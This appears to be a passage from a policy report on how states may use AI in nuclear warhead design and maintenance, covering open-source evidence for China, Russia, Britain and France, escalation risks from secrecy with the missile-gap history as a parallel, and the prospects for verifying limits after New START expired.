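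Supercomputer lists give a machine's size and often its type of chip. Scientific Computing World's *CEA launches its new EXA1 supercomputer* reports that the first part of EXA1, a computer belonging to the military division of France's atomic energy commission (CEA), ranked 14th in the world on the TOP500 list. It had 12,960 general-purpose processors and a speed of 23.2 petaflops, or 23.2 million billion calculations a second. General-purpose processors suit traditional simulation better than the training of large neural networks, which suggests that AI is not the machine's main purpose. But owners choose whether to submit a machine to the list, so it may omit secret ones.

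Official statements can settle a question, because a government knows what its laboratories do. But it also chooses what to disclose, and readers can easily mistake a statement about one subject for a statement about another. For example, SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, records that in 2024 China and the United States affirmed the importance of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment does not restrict the use of AI in warhead work.

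Satellite images show buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. The French machine drew 4.96 megawatts, nearly all of which became heat, so an analyst might spot the cooling plant for a computer of that size. The plant would look the same whatever program the computer ran. Images are more useful for tracking production, since a new factory suggests that a state wants to make more warheads, but it is not evidence that the state uses AI to make them.

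An analyst can infer more by combining sources. If one institute published a machine-learning model of ageing explosives, advertised for someone to maintain it and bought scanners to supply it with data, all three would be hard to explain unless the model was being used in some way on stored weapons.

### China

China has about 600 nuclear warheads and is producing more, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). The China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP) is the only organisation that develops and produces these warheads, according to a recruitment notice from CAEP's Institute of Chemical Materials.

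The notice is unusually informative about warhead work. The institute has more than 1,000 staff, and one of its research fields is "stockpile science", which includes how materials age and how to monitor them with sensors and inspect them without damage. NNSA wants to use AI for these tasks. One vacancy was for research on advanced inspection and was open to specialists in precision instruments, non-destructive testing or applied mechanics.

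Researchers linked to the same institute also work on machine learning. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed learned models of how explosives and similar materials react, described in *Knowledge-Guided Construction of Machine Learning Potentials for Reactive Behavior in Energetic Materials*. A machine learning potential approximates slow quantum calculations of the forces between atoms, so that researchers can simulate more atoms over longer periods. Two of the 15 authors list the CAEP institute as an employer, both of whom also list a university in Nanjing. The subject matters for warheads, which contain conventional explosives, but also for ordinary munitions, which the institute works on too.

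CAEP also has suitable hardware. It has been on a US export blacklist since 1997, yet it obtained chips made by companies such as Intel and Nvidia from resellers in China at least a dozen times from 2020 onwards, according to a Wall Street Journal review of procurement documents reported by Data Center Dynamics. The Register's *China shops around US bans to power its nuclear weapons research program* (2023) adds that CAEP probably also used shell companies.

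The Journal found at least 34 CAEP papers from the previous decade that mentioned research with American chips. Nuclear experts judged that at least seven of them concerned the upkeep of the nuclear stockpile. This is the closest public link between CAEP's computing and its warheads, but it does not show that the work involved machine learning, because weapons scientists used such chips for conventional simulation long before they took up neural networks.

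Two other Chinese projects apply AI to nuclear work other than maintaining warheads. The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025) describes a neural network for verifying arms-control agreements, trained on millions of simulated components to tell real warheads from decoys. *Development of Nuclear Science and Technology Enpowered by Artificial Intelligence* is a review by the China Institute of Atomic Energy, which is separate from CAEP, of its own use of AI in reactor engineering, nuclear safety, radiochemistry and similar fields.

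The review is still useful because it openly reports weaknesses as well as breakthroughs in several fields: good training data are scarce, arrangements for sharing data are poor, and computing power falls short of that at the world's leading institutions. It warns that large models need extensive, strict testing before they are used in critical nuclear work. CAEP may have similar problems, or it may have better data and computers because it has priority. An institute planning its next investments also has some reason to stress what it lacks.

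Direct contact between laboratories could answer some of these questions, because a visiting specialist, unlike a reader of published papers, can ask a colleague whether a method worked well. US weapons laboratories began the first US–Chinese collaborations on nuclear security, according to a history by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). The centre describes China as a latecomer to nuclear science that was eager to learn and now has some of the world's most modern nuclear research facilities.

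### How far one paper goes

*Discontinuity Computing Using Physics-Informed Neural Network* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) is a good test of what an outsider can infer. All eight authors worked at the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics in Beijing, which belongs to CAEP. The paper deals with shock waves, thin fronts at which pressure and density jump. Explosives produce shock waves, so any code that simulates a warhead has to handle them well.

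The researchers used a network trained with a penalty for breaking the equations of fluid flow, similar to the physics penalty described earlier for heat. Such networks do badly at shocks because the equations contain rates of change, which become enormous at a sudden jump. A few points near the shock can then dominate the training and make the result less accurate elsewhere.

Liu and colleagues reduced the penalty at points where the fluid is strongly compressed. This let the training focus on the smooth regions on either side, while the flow squeezed the badly fitted zone into a thin front. They report a substantial improvement over WENO-Z, an established conventional method, on standard fluid problems.

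An outsider can conclude with near certainty that by 2022 scientists at a Chinese weapons institute understood this kind of network and could improve it. It is also reasonable to think they chose to study shocks partly because shocks matter to their employer. Further conclusions are much less certain, because researchers who study aircraft, fusion or exploding stars also need to simulate shocks, and a method that works on a simple textbook flow may fail on a complicated one with many materials.

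Suppose an analyst estimates a 50 percent chance that the institute tried the method on a weapons problem, if so, a 30 percent chance that it adopted the method in a working code, and if it did, a 50 percent chance that the code influenced a judgement about a warhead. The chance that all three happened is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.075, or 7.5 percent. The numbers are invented, but even fairly generous guesses at each step leave a small overall chance.

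A large set of papers can support a stronger conclusion. If each of 20 such papers had an independent 7.5 percent chance of describing a method that had influenced a judgement, the probability that at least one of the methods had done so would be 1 − 0.925²⁰, or about 79 percent. The analyst could then be fairly confident that CAEP had used machine learning somewhere in its warhead work, without knowing where. But independence is a generous assumption. If CAEP had a rule against relying on learned models in weapons codes, that rule would have kept all 20 methods from influencing a judgement.

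### Russia

Russia has two warhead design laboratories. The one in Sarov, known by its Russian initials VNIIEF, dates from 1946 and developed the first Soviet atomic bomb, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The other is in Snezhinsk, in the Urals.

Sarov is also home to the National Centre of Physics and Mathematics, which the state nuclear corporation Rosatom helped to found. The centre has a research programme on AI and large datasets in technical, industrial, natural and social systems. The nuclear industry site Atommedia reported that the centre held a school on the subject for about 100 students and young scientists, with support from one of VNIIEF's institutes. The topics included memristors (electronic components that retain a record of the current that has passed through them) and the structure of the human brain.

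The most concrete result also involves memristors. In a January 2026 presentation, Igor Kalyaev, an academician who helps lead the AI programme, described prototype radiation-resistant memristor chips meant for AI. Their memory banks hold up to 32 kilobits (about 4 kilobytes), less than the text of two printed pages. One version uses a 0.35-micrometre manufacturing process, which leading chipmakers were using in the 1990s. Such chips could be useful in satellites, reactors or weapons, but even a chip made for a warhead would not show that anyone had used AI to design or assess the warhead.

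The school and the chips show that Russia is developing AI expertise near the VNIIEF weapons laboratory, with some of the laboratory's support, but not that VNIIEF's weapons designers use it. For Snezhinsk, there is no reliable public evidence either way.

### Britain

Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) designs and makes the country's warheads. It is developing a replacement warhead called Astraea without explosive tests and will rely instead on simulation, supercomputers and lasers, according to Breaking Defense (2024).

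AWE has been fairly open about its computers. It announced Vulcan, a seven-petaflop machine, and its head of high-performance computing told Data Center Dynamics that such computing "underpins the vast majority of our science-based programs". A defence ministry paper discussed in The War Zone's *How The U.K. Will Test Its New Nuclear Warhead* mentions a newer machine, Valiant, and links the replacement warhead to EPURE, a centre in France for hydrodynamic experiments. These disclosures do not distinguish the use of AI from conventional simulation.

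The best evidence about AI is a partnership between AWE and the Hartree Centre, a public computing laboratory. According to the Hartree Centre's *AWE launches new centre of excellence in scientific computing*, the two will investigate machine learning and exascale computing (machines about a thousand times faster than one petaflop). The centre was to be the first of ten over five years. This is an official statement that a foreign weapons laboratory wants to explore machine learning for its own purposes, which is more than an outsider can learn from a paper. But it gives no results, and some of AWE's work is unrelated to warheads.

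Britain may also learn from American experience, because it is developing Astraea in parallel with the US W93. If NNSA uses AI on the W93, AWE's specialists could see some of the methods or results. The public record does not show whether they have seen any.

### France

France has disclosed a good deal about its simulation programme but very little about any use of AI in warhead work. Vincenzo Salvetti, then head of CEA's military division, told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that the division had about 5,100 employees, 75 percent of whom (roughly 3,800 people) worked on nuclear weapons and the simulation programme. According to a brochure of CEA internships for 2026, the design of French warheads and the guarantee of their safety and reliability rest on that programme.

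France's defence computing capacity has grown quickly. CEA's *Defence computing facilities* lists EXA1 at 35 petaflops and describes it as reserved for defence programmes. According to CEA (2026), further parts installed by 2024 raised the total above 100 petaflops and were designed with exascale machines in mind. Since most exascale machines rely on graphics chips, the newer parts may be much better suited to AI than the first. The original TOP500 entry is therefore an outdated guide to what France could do.

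France also has the Laser Mégajoule, which aims 176 beams at a target a few millimetres across to reproduce conditions in a working nuclear weapon. French scientists could use its shots to check a learned model, as Livermore did with its ignition forecast. So France has the means to develop AI for warhead work and test part of it, but there is no reliable public evidence that it has applied learned models to its warheads.

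### India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

There appears to be no well-documented public case of AI in warhead work in India, Pakistan, North Korea or Israel. The first three each claim to have exploded six nuclear devices, which would give them very little test data for adjusting or checking a learned model. They could still train surrogate models on simulations or use ordinary inspection software in their factories. Israel does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons, so it is very unlikely to describe how it maintains them. All four states have some computer scientists who could do this work, but so do many countries without nuclear weapons, so having that expertise is not evidence of its use on warheads.

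### Why the American record is larger

No other nuclear-armed state has disclosed anything comparable to the American strategy, budget figures and accounts of Venado and Aires Tide.

Much of the difference comes from politics and law. NNSA has to explain its spending to Congress every year, and nominees answer senators' questions in writing. Its laboratories compete with technology companies for staff, so they have a reason to advertise their tools. Officials may also want rivals to know about the tools, since the deterrent effect Williams hopes for depends on it. Chinese officials do not answer to an independent legislature, and China has traditionally gained some protection from keeping others unsure about its forces.

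If one state has 20 uses of AI in warhead work and discloses ten, while another has 40 and discloses two, outsiders will count five times as many uses in the first state, although it has half as many. A simple count could also exaggerate American use, because many of the US entries are plans or pilots.

Each state's needs and data would be better clues to who uses AI most. The United States has the largest archive of explosive tests and some of the fastest computers, which favours using machine learning to assess old warheads. China has data from fewer tests, but it is making new warheads, and large-scale production yields many similar parts that a machine-learning model can inspect. The public evidence cannot rule out that the United States leads in simulation while China uses AI just as much on the production line.

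## How secrecy about AI in warhead work could lead to escalation

A government watching a rival's weapons laboratories has spies and satellites that outside researchers lack. Even so, it may learn that the laboratories use AI without learning how well the AI works. It then has to act on a guess, and if it guesses wrong, it may build weapons it does not need or adopt more dangerous plans for a crisis.

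AI in warhead work has not caused any documented nuclear crisis. The argument that it could is based on past misjudgements of rival weapons programmes and on research into other military uses of AI. A rival that overestimates how fast new warheads could appear may build more of its own, which harms arms-race stability. If it thinks another country's arsenal has become much better or much less reliable, it may change its crisis plans, which harms crisis stability. A state can also misjudge its own warheads. That mostly leads to unnecessary building or testing, but it could harm crisis stability if leaders discovered a serious fault at a bad moment.

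### Building more weapons in answer to a guess

Suppose the United States announces that AI has made weapons design several times faster, but keeps the models and their results secret. A rival's analysts cannot tell pilot projects from routine use, and they conclude that a new American warhead could appear in five years instead of fifteen. If the rival would need ten years to respond, waiting for proof could leave it behind for years, so it expands its production now. American satellites detect the new factories but cannot show why the rival built them. Congress then funds more American warheads, which the rival takes as proof that it was right to expand.

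A government may prepare for a breakthrough that it thinks unlikely. In this invented example, preparing costs 1 whatever happens, and being unprepared for a real breakthrough costs 10:

| | No breakthrough | Breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1 | 1 |
| Do not prepare | 0 | 10 |

If preparing costs the rival 1 unit and being unprepared for a breakthrough would mean a loss of 10, the rival's decision depends on how likely it thinks a breakthrough is. If it puts the chance at p, its expected loss from not preparing is 10p, so preparing is the better choice when p is above 10 percent. At 20 percent, the expected loss is 2, so the rival prepares. If credible information lowers its estimate to 5 percent, the expected loss falls to 0.5 and the rival does better to save its money, even though the American warheads are the same in both cases.

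The information has to be hard to fake. To lower a careful analyst's estimate of the chance of a breakthrough from 20 percent to 5 percent, a piece of evidence must be 4.75 times as likely to appear if there has been no breakthrough as if there has been one. An official denial is weak evidence because a government might well issue one in either case.

The result also depends on how large leaders think the losses would be. If they expect a loss of 100 instead of 10 from being unprepared, they will prepare whenever they put the chance above 1 percent, so an estimate of 5 percent will not reassure them. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for much of the 1960s, said that security depends on assuming "a worst plausible case" (McNamara (1967), in *Mutual Deterrence*). But a rival may hold back if it foresees that its own build-up will provoke an American one. If the loss from being unprepared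 is 10 and the American response adds 1.5 to the loss from preparing, the threshold rises to 25 percent, and a rival whose estimate is 20 percent does not prepare.

The rival's analysts may also realise that designing warheads faster does not mean producing them faster. NNSA scrapped four plans for plutonium pit factories in two decades, according to Physics Today's *Despite unknowns, NNSA plunges ahead on plutonium pits* (2023). A rival that can watch factories therefore has good reason to expect new warheads to arrive slowly. This is only partly reassuring because, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *New Explosive Cores for Nuclear Weapons Unnecessary, Scientists Say* points out, NNSA has thousands of old pits in reserve, and a warhead designed around those would not have to wait for a new factory.

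Even a rival that believes the United States has made a breakthrough may decide not to match it. Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, wrote that the supposed iron law of action and reaction between rivals is "made in fact of plastic" (Wohlstetter 1974). He noted that McNamara had cited the growth of Soviet missile forces as a reason not to build a large missile defence. A rival worried about new American warheads might likewise spend its money on hiding its missiles rather than building more, which would alarm Washington much less.

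### The missile gap

American intelligence made an error of this kind after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. That December, analysts judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In February 1960 they projected 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961. In September 1961 they estimated that it actually had 10 to 25. Howard Stoertz, an intelligence official, reconstructed the mistake in a 1968 study, filed with the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970).

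The analysts knew a lot about the missile but did not know how many there were. They could estimate its range, accuracy and reliability by monitoring test flights, but they could not see into the factories or search all the places where the missiles might be. They decided that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean that no missiles had been deployed. In a draft briefing of February 1961, the senior analyst Sherman Kent wrote that they would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave numbers anyway because the missile was too great a threat to leave out of defence planning.

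Their main error was misjudging a Soviet decision. The missile worked but was cumbersome, and in about 1958 Soviet leaders apparently chose to deploy only a few and wait for a better one. An analyst could make the same mistake about AI. Aires Tide, NNSA's demonstration flight-test vehicle, is evidence that American laboratories can use AI in a fast design project, but not that NNSA has chosen to develop warheads that way.

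Soviet boasting made the error more likely. The September 1961 estimate, published in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), observes that Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength". High figures also persisted because of disagreement within the US government. In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara later recalled that the Air Force and the CIA had produced separate estimates. Even after the new evidence arrived, the Air Force's intelligence chief believed there had been about 50 launchers in mid-1961, partly because he thought the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy suggested a large force.

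Two presidents struggled to make policy in response to the imagined Soviet lead, according to the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?*. The mistake's effect on the number of American missiles is less clear. In October 1961, a month after the correction, McNamara still recommended money for 150 more Minuteman missiles and six missile submarines, according to Smith's *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor*. He wanted to be able to hit military targets if deterrence failed, which was a reason to build with or without a gap. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, wrote that McNamara picked that number because Congress would find it "acceptably large", as quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2011). The overestimate probably encouraged the build-up, but domestic politics and war plans could sustain it even without the mistake.

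The comparison with AI fails in an important way, because missiles are large objects that satellites can photograph, while no satellite can count surrogate models or measure how good they are. The first successful American spy satellite flew in August 1960, and a mission in late 1961 proved that Siberia was not full of hidden missiles, according to Day's *Of myths and missiles*. However, the CIA (1975) also credits secret agents and intercepted communications with helping to close the gap, and a government could use both against a weapons laboratory today.

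The missiles were also a more direct threat. American analysts feared that the missiles could destroy poorly protected bomber bases in a surprise attack. Design software threatens nobody until a factory builds the warhead and the military mounts it on a missile or aircraft. A rival would have a fair chance of noticing some of those steps.

The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 is a closer parallel to AI in one respect, because the hidden activity was weapons science. Miller, Brown and Alonso wrote in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (1987) that the Soviet Union used the pause to prepare the most complex series of tests either country had conducted, while the American laboratories lost skilled people. All three worked at Livermore and were arguing against tighter limits on testing, so they had a reason to stress the danger. A government that remembers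 such a surprise may prefer to overestimate its rival the next time. The Soviet preparations became known when the explosions began, but a laboratory can use AI for years without any comparable event to reveal it.

### Misjudging one's own warheads

Secrecy also limits who can find mistakes in a state's assessment of its own weapons. If only a few specialists are allowed to see a machine-learning model's results, and they share its assumptions, an error can go unnoticed for years.

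Confident assessments have been wrong before. Miller and colleagues reported that a third of the warhead designs deployed since 1958 later needed explosive tests to resolve problems. Nuclear testing had revealed the problem in three quarters of those cases. About a quarter of the designs therefore had a problem that only testing revealed, although the laboratories had thought each one reliable when it entered service.

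In another case, a warhead that was ready for deployment produced only a small fraction of its expected explosive power in a final test. Its designers had already modelled it extensively and put it through non-nuclear tests and successful nuclear tests. They corrected the fault, but in 1987 they still could not reproduce the failure in a simulation built from basic physics. A surrogate model trained on such simulations would presumably have failed to predict the fault too.

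These failures give more reason to worry about new designs than about old ones. Miller and colleagues acknowledged that the laboratories had fixed most stockpile problems without a nuclear test. According to a summary by the American Physical Society, a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that US warheads could stay reliable without testing if the laboratories kept good staff and inspected components carefully. The panel expected most ageing problems to appear in non-nuclear parts, which the laboratories can test fully.

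Faulty warheads deter as well as sound ones as long as both governments believe they work. The danger comes if a government discovers a hidden fault, especially during a confrontation. Leaders who suddenly doubted much of their arsenal might put the rest on higher alert, which the rival might take as preparation for an attack. The leaders might also order an explosive test, which the rival could mistake for the start of a new weapons programme.

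Having several types of warhead protects a country well against hidden faults, unless one mistake affects them all. Suppose it has three types, each with a 20 percent chance of a serious hidden fault. If the faults are independent, the chance that all three types are faulty is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. If the 20 percent comes from a flaw in one model that specialists used for all three, the chance that all three are faulty is 20 percent.

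Unfounded doubt about warheads that still work does harm more slowly. *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) argues that NNSA is risking nuclear instability to fix a problem that leading scientists think does not exist. NNSA also wants new pits for new weapons. No public evidence shows that AI has contributed to the rush, but a learned model that exaggerated ageing could do so. Sharon Weiner, a nuclear policy scholar at American University, says that other countries may find such investment provocative (Physics Today's *US continues push to restart plutonium pit production*). They would see new factories but might not believe that the US built them because of a technical worry.

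The same institution could trust AI too much at one time and too little at another. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that people often trust a new technology too much when their enthusiasm exceeds its performance. Later they may trust it too little, even though it has improved. In the American Civil War, for example, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles when better types were already mature. With experience, trust eventually comes to match performance. Weapons laboratories may find this adjustment unusually hard because, without explosive tests, they get little direct evidence of whether their trust in a model was justified.

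### Changing plans for a crisis

Beliefs about warheads are most dangerous when they change what a government would do within hours. For instance, if a leak suggested that a model had badly misjudged how American warheads were ageing, a rival that believed it might take American threats less seriously and push further in a confrontation. Washington, confident that its weapons work, could mistake this for recklessness and respond more forcefully than it otherwise would.

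The rival would need extreme doubts about a large arsenal's reliability before an attack looked safe. In his 1967 speech, McNamara said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons. He estimated that 400 of them could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Leaving aside losses to enemy attack and defences, about 82 percent of the 2,200 would have had to fail to leave fewer than 400 working. A leaked report on ageing is unlikely to persuade a careful leader that so many would fail. Much smaller doubts could make an attack look safe against a country that expects only a handful of its warheads to survive.

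A rival could also mistakenly believe that AI had made American warheads much better, and fear for its missile silos and buried command posts. It might then disperse its forces earlier in a crisis, or plan to launch on warning, before the incoming weapons arrive. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, expect that a perceived technological imbalance could push states towards launch on warning, although they are discussing AI in nuclear forces, not in warhead design. A government with such a policy may have only minutes to tell a real attack from a false alarm.

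The first step in this chain of events is the weakest, because better warheads do little to make a disarming attack possible. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, the main obstacles are that an attacker does not know where the other side's missiles and submarines are, and lacks missiles fast and precise enough to destroy silos in time. An 80,000 Hours interview on AI and deterrence likewise emphasizes a secure ability to retaliate rather than the number or power of warheads. Stanciuc reports that Chinese military researchers fear AI that finds missiles. Reports of better American warheads would probably worry them most if they also thought the United States could find the targets.

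During the 1963 debate on banning most nuclear tests, McNamara judged that if the Soviet Union suddenly broke the ban, no single series of tests could give it a lasting lead or a "superweapon" that would neutralise the American deterrent, according to Time's *The Atomic Arsenal*. It is hard to see how better design software could provide either without any nuclear tests.

Fear of limited nuclear use is more plausible, because it doesn't require the rival to think its whole arsenal is in danger. Perry World House reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, has said the United States will focus on "rationally employable, limited options" to manage escalation in a conventional war. Williams, NNSA's administrator, wants to be able to field "bespoke" nuclear weapons quickly. A rival that considered both statements together might expect the United States to use a small nuclear weapon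 early in a war, and might plan to use one first. This is an inference, and there is no public evidence that any government has changed its plans because of AI in warhead design.

### What research on command and control can add

Most research on AI and nuclear stability concerns command and control. Su and colleagues examine risks in three areas, none of which is warhead work: command systems, the ability to retaliate, and non-nuclear weapons that use AI. Shanahan, a retired general who is very worried about AI in command and control, expects AI to be "highly valuable" in warhead design and safety (Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). He offers this as an example of clear value at minimal risk.

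Even for command and control, Horowitz finds too little evidence to show whether AI strengthens or weakens stability. Adoption is also at an early stage. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" to other uses at the Pentagon.

Several of the field's conclusions also apply to warhead work, with some changes. People can trust a model too much in either setting, though in a laboratory they are more likely to do so from habit than from panic. Shanahan warns that the mere perception that a state is bringing AI into nuclear command could be destabilising. Reports of AI in warhead work could also cause alarm, but less, because they give a rival no reason to fear an accidental launch. Horowitz argues that a state confident in its ability to retaliate is less likely to take dangerous risks with AI. Such a state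 also has less reason to react when it hears that a rival's warheads have improved. The warnings about speed do not apply directly, because nobody has to act on a warhead assessment within minutes.

### Whether secrecy is the real danger

Warhead work has always been secret. Miller and colleagues wrote in 1987 that the United States had gained little insight into the Soviet warhead programme since 1963, when both countries moved their tests underground. The two countries still avoided nuclear war, so secrecy about warheads does not lead to war by itself. AI could make this secrecy more dangerous if hidden work begins to produce results much faster than rivals expect.

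Governments also have fewer ways to correct their mistakes now that no treaty limits American and Russian strategic forces. The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed outcome. Perry World House says China's reasons for expanding its forces remain uncertain. In September, two months before the Shenzhen summit, Kimball complained that the Trump administration had not engaged constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons.

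An article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy, argues that chronic uncertainty about the nuclear balance could encourage arms racing and aggressive spying, but could also make governments less willing to strike first. Suppose a country would gain 10 units from a successful surprise attack but lose 1,000 if its rival retaliated. It would need to be more than 99 percent sure of avoiding retaliation before attacking made sense. The rival in the earlier example, however, started preparing at a 10 percent chance of a breakthrough. Doubt about a rival's warheads can therefore lead a government to build up its own forces while still deterring it from attacking.

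US officials were wary of relying on this effect in the early 1960s. A policy paper published by the State Department warned that deterrence should not depend only on an enemy's caution in the face of uncertainty, because "enemy leaders may not be cautious". It added that such a policy could weaken American resolve in a crisis. Uncertainty also stops helping if a government is unsure whether its own forces would survive an attack, because it then has a reason to use them early.

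Like secrecy, publicity can cause alarm. In June 2026 NNSA displayed Aires Tide on the National Mall in Washington. Fox News' *Trump admin unveils 11-foot-tall, AI-designed nuclear test flight vehicle* (2026) reported that the agency was promoting a faster and cheaper way to strengthen deterrence amid competition with China. A foreign analyst could tell from the display that the Americans were proud of their speed, but not how well the method would work for a warhead. In the preparation example, such publicity might raise a rival's estimate from 5 percent to 20 percent. The Modern War Institute article advises American officials to temper sweeping claims about AI wonder weapons for much the same reason.

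Full disclosure would not always reassure a rival either, because it helps only when the truth is less alarming than what the rival already believes. If AI really had produced a breakthrough, credible information about it would raise the rival's estimate of what AI had achieved and give it a sound reason to prepare.

The best reason to expect little escalation is that warhead programmes are slow, which leaves time to correct mistaken fears. Analysts corrected the mistaken belief in a missile gap in less than four years, and a new warhead can take much longer. But the time available depends on when a rival would see convincing signs of a programme. In the mid-1960s McNamara told President Johnson that the United States might not detect a Soviet programme for missiles with several independently aimed warheads until about three years before large-scale deployment (*Draft Memorandum From Secretary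 of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*).

If a government needs eight years to respond to a new weapon and expects three years' warning, it has to start five years before it sees any sign of the weapon. If it believes AI has cut the warning to one year, it has to start seven years before. It can limit the cost of a mistake by beginning with design studies, which are cheap to cancel, and delaying new factories until the evidence is better.

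## Whether limits or declarations could be verified

If rivals could check how American laboratories use AI, they would have less reason to assume the worst. Governments have checked one another's nuclear forces for half a century, but mostly by counting large objects. Machine learning models are computer files, which are harder to count, and the United States would have the same difficulty checking Russian or Chinese models.

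### What inspectors used to count

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in all, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says the two sides exchanged data regularly and inspected each other's nuclear bases at short notice. Before the pandemic they made eighteen inspections a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it, which were hidden under covers.

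Negotiators often accepted a less accurate number because they could check it. New START counted each bomber as a single warhead, although the Federation of American Scientists estimates that up to 800 weapons are available for American bombers.

Counting missiles was not always enough to verify a treaty. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the radiation detector used to distinguish them by the neutrons their warheads emitted. Verifying limits on explosive testing also relies on a physical signal, the ground shaking caused by an underground explosion.

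Fujimoto and Benz argue that these checks work because independent experts can repeat a physical measurement and compare it with an agreed standard. They find no equivalent for AI. They worry mainly that nobody can reliably predict whether a military AI system will behave dangerously. A rival trying to verify a model used in warhead work would first have to find out that the model exists.

A treaty would also have to define what it limits. If it capped the number of surrogate models, a laboratory could merge ten of them into one network. If it capped computing time, a laboratory could train a model elsewhere and bring in the finished file. A ban on parts designed by AI would require the parties to agree on what counts as AI design. For Aires Tide, software proposed options and engineers chose among them, so one party could truthfully say that AI designed a part while another said that engineers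 did.

### What remains after New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and for the first time since 1972 no treaty caps US and Russian strategic weapons. RFE/RL reported that the two countries also no longer have binding inspections or a verification regime. Much of the checking had already stopped in early 2023, when Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data, notifications and telemetry (the measurements a missile transmits in flight). The United States withheld its own in return.

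Each side still has its national technical means, such as satellites and the interception of signals, and these are fairly capable. Without inspectors, the State Department judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may have exceeded it by a small number. The uncertainty in that judgment reflects the limits of these methods. A silo looks the same from orbit whether its missile carries one warhead or three. The United States has 400 land-based missiles with one warhead each, and about half of them could carry three, which would raise the total to about 800 without new silos.

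The Federation of American Scientists describes a proposal for "cooperative technical means", in which states would agree to let each other monitor missile launchers and bombers by remote sensing. This could replace some of the work inspectors did at the bases. It would not help monitor the laboratories, because satellite images show only their roofs and cooling equipment. The federation also warns that budget cuts at the State Department, at NNSA's nonproliferation office and in the intelligence services have reduced the American capacity to carry out any new agreement.

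Talks have made little progress. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea but apparently never answered the offer. On the day the treaty expired, he called instead for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026). Six months later the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* reported that the two countries were not discussing the subject.

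The United States (2026) told the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in May that it was seeking partners for new multilateral agreements. China's representative had already told the conference that China had "no interest" in the proposed talks, which he saw as a way to shift responsibility for disarmament onto others. After the conference, a Russian deputy foreign minister said the conditions for such a dialogue were lacking, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*. In Shenzhen in November, the three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, which could in principle cover AI in warhead work. But Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply, according to Reuters.

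### Measures short of a limit

Su and colleagues think outright bans on military AI capabilities are unlikely, because states want the advantage, and suggest that agreements on behaviour might work better. They propose that states work out principles for AI in nuclear matters beyond command and control. They also propose safety standards for a nuclear weapon's whole life cycle. They do not say how a rival would check compliance in a warhead laboratory, so the following assessment of five possible measures is largely inference.

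A government could declare which uses of AI it permits. For example, it might say that its laboratories use learned models to search for designs but never as the only basis for certification. The United States has come close to this in its strategies and budget requests, although it can change those at any time. A declaration gives a rival something to compare with intercepted messages or defectors' accounts, and makes a later discovery of cheating more embarrassing. The declaration might also expose which parts of the work are slow or short of staff. A state could evade its declaration by defining the categories loosely, or by accurately calling a surrogate model "simulation software".

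Notice of new warhead types would be more informative, because it concerns weapons rather than the software behind them. If each state announced when it began developing a warhead and when it finished the first one, a rival could measure how long the work took, which matters more to it than how the work was done. If warheads still took 12 years, that would be good evidence that development had not become much faster. It would also be hard to fake, since a state able to finish in four years would have to delay its own weapon by eight.

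This evidence would arrive late, though, and would not reveal what a laboratory could do in an emergency. A state would risk revealing the warhead's existence, its schedule and perhaps its purpose. The United States already publishes much of this in its budget, so it would give up less than Russia or China. The easiest evasion is to describe a new warhead as a modification of an old one. Defining a new warhead as one whose main nuclear components had changed would be stricter, but inspectors could not check this without learning about the design.

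Exchanges between laboratories could show how good the other side's specialists are and how carefully they work. The early US–Chinese collaborations on nuclear security are a precedent for such exchanges between weapons laboratories. Both sides could train a surrogate model on the same harmless problem, such as heat flowing through a metal block, and compare their error rates and methods of checking. They would learn whether the other side tests its models outside the range of the training data, a habit that probably carries over to secret work. Visitors might also pick up useful techniques or try to recruit their hosts. A state could mislead its visitors by sending its weaker scientists, or by showing careful methods that its weapons designers do not follow.

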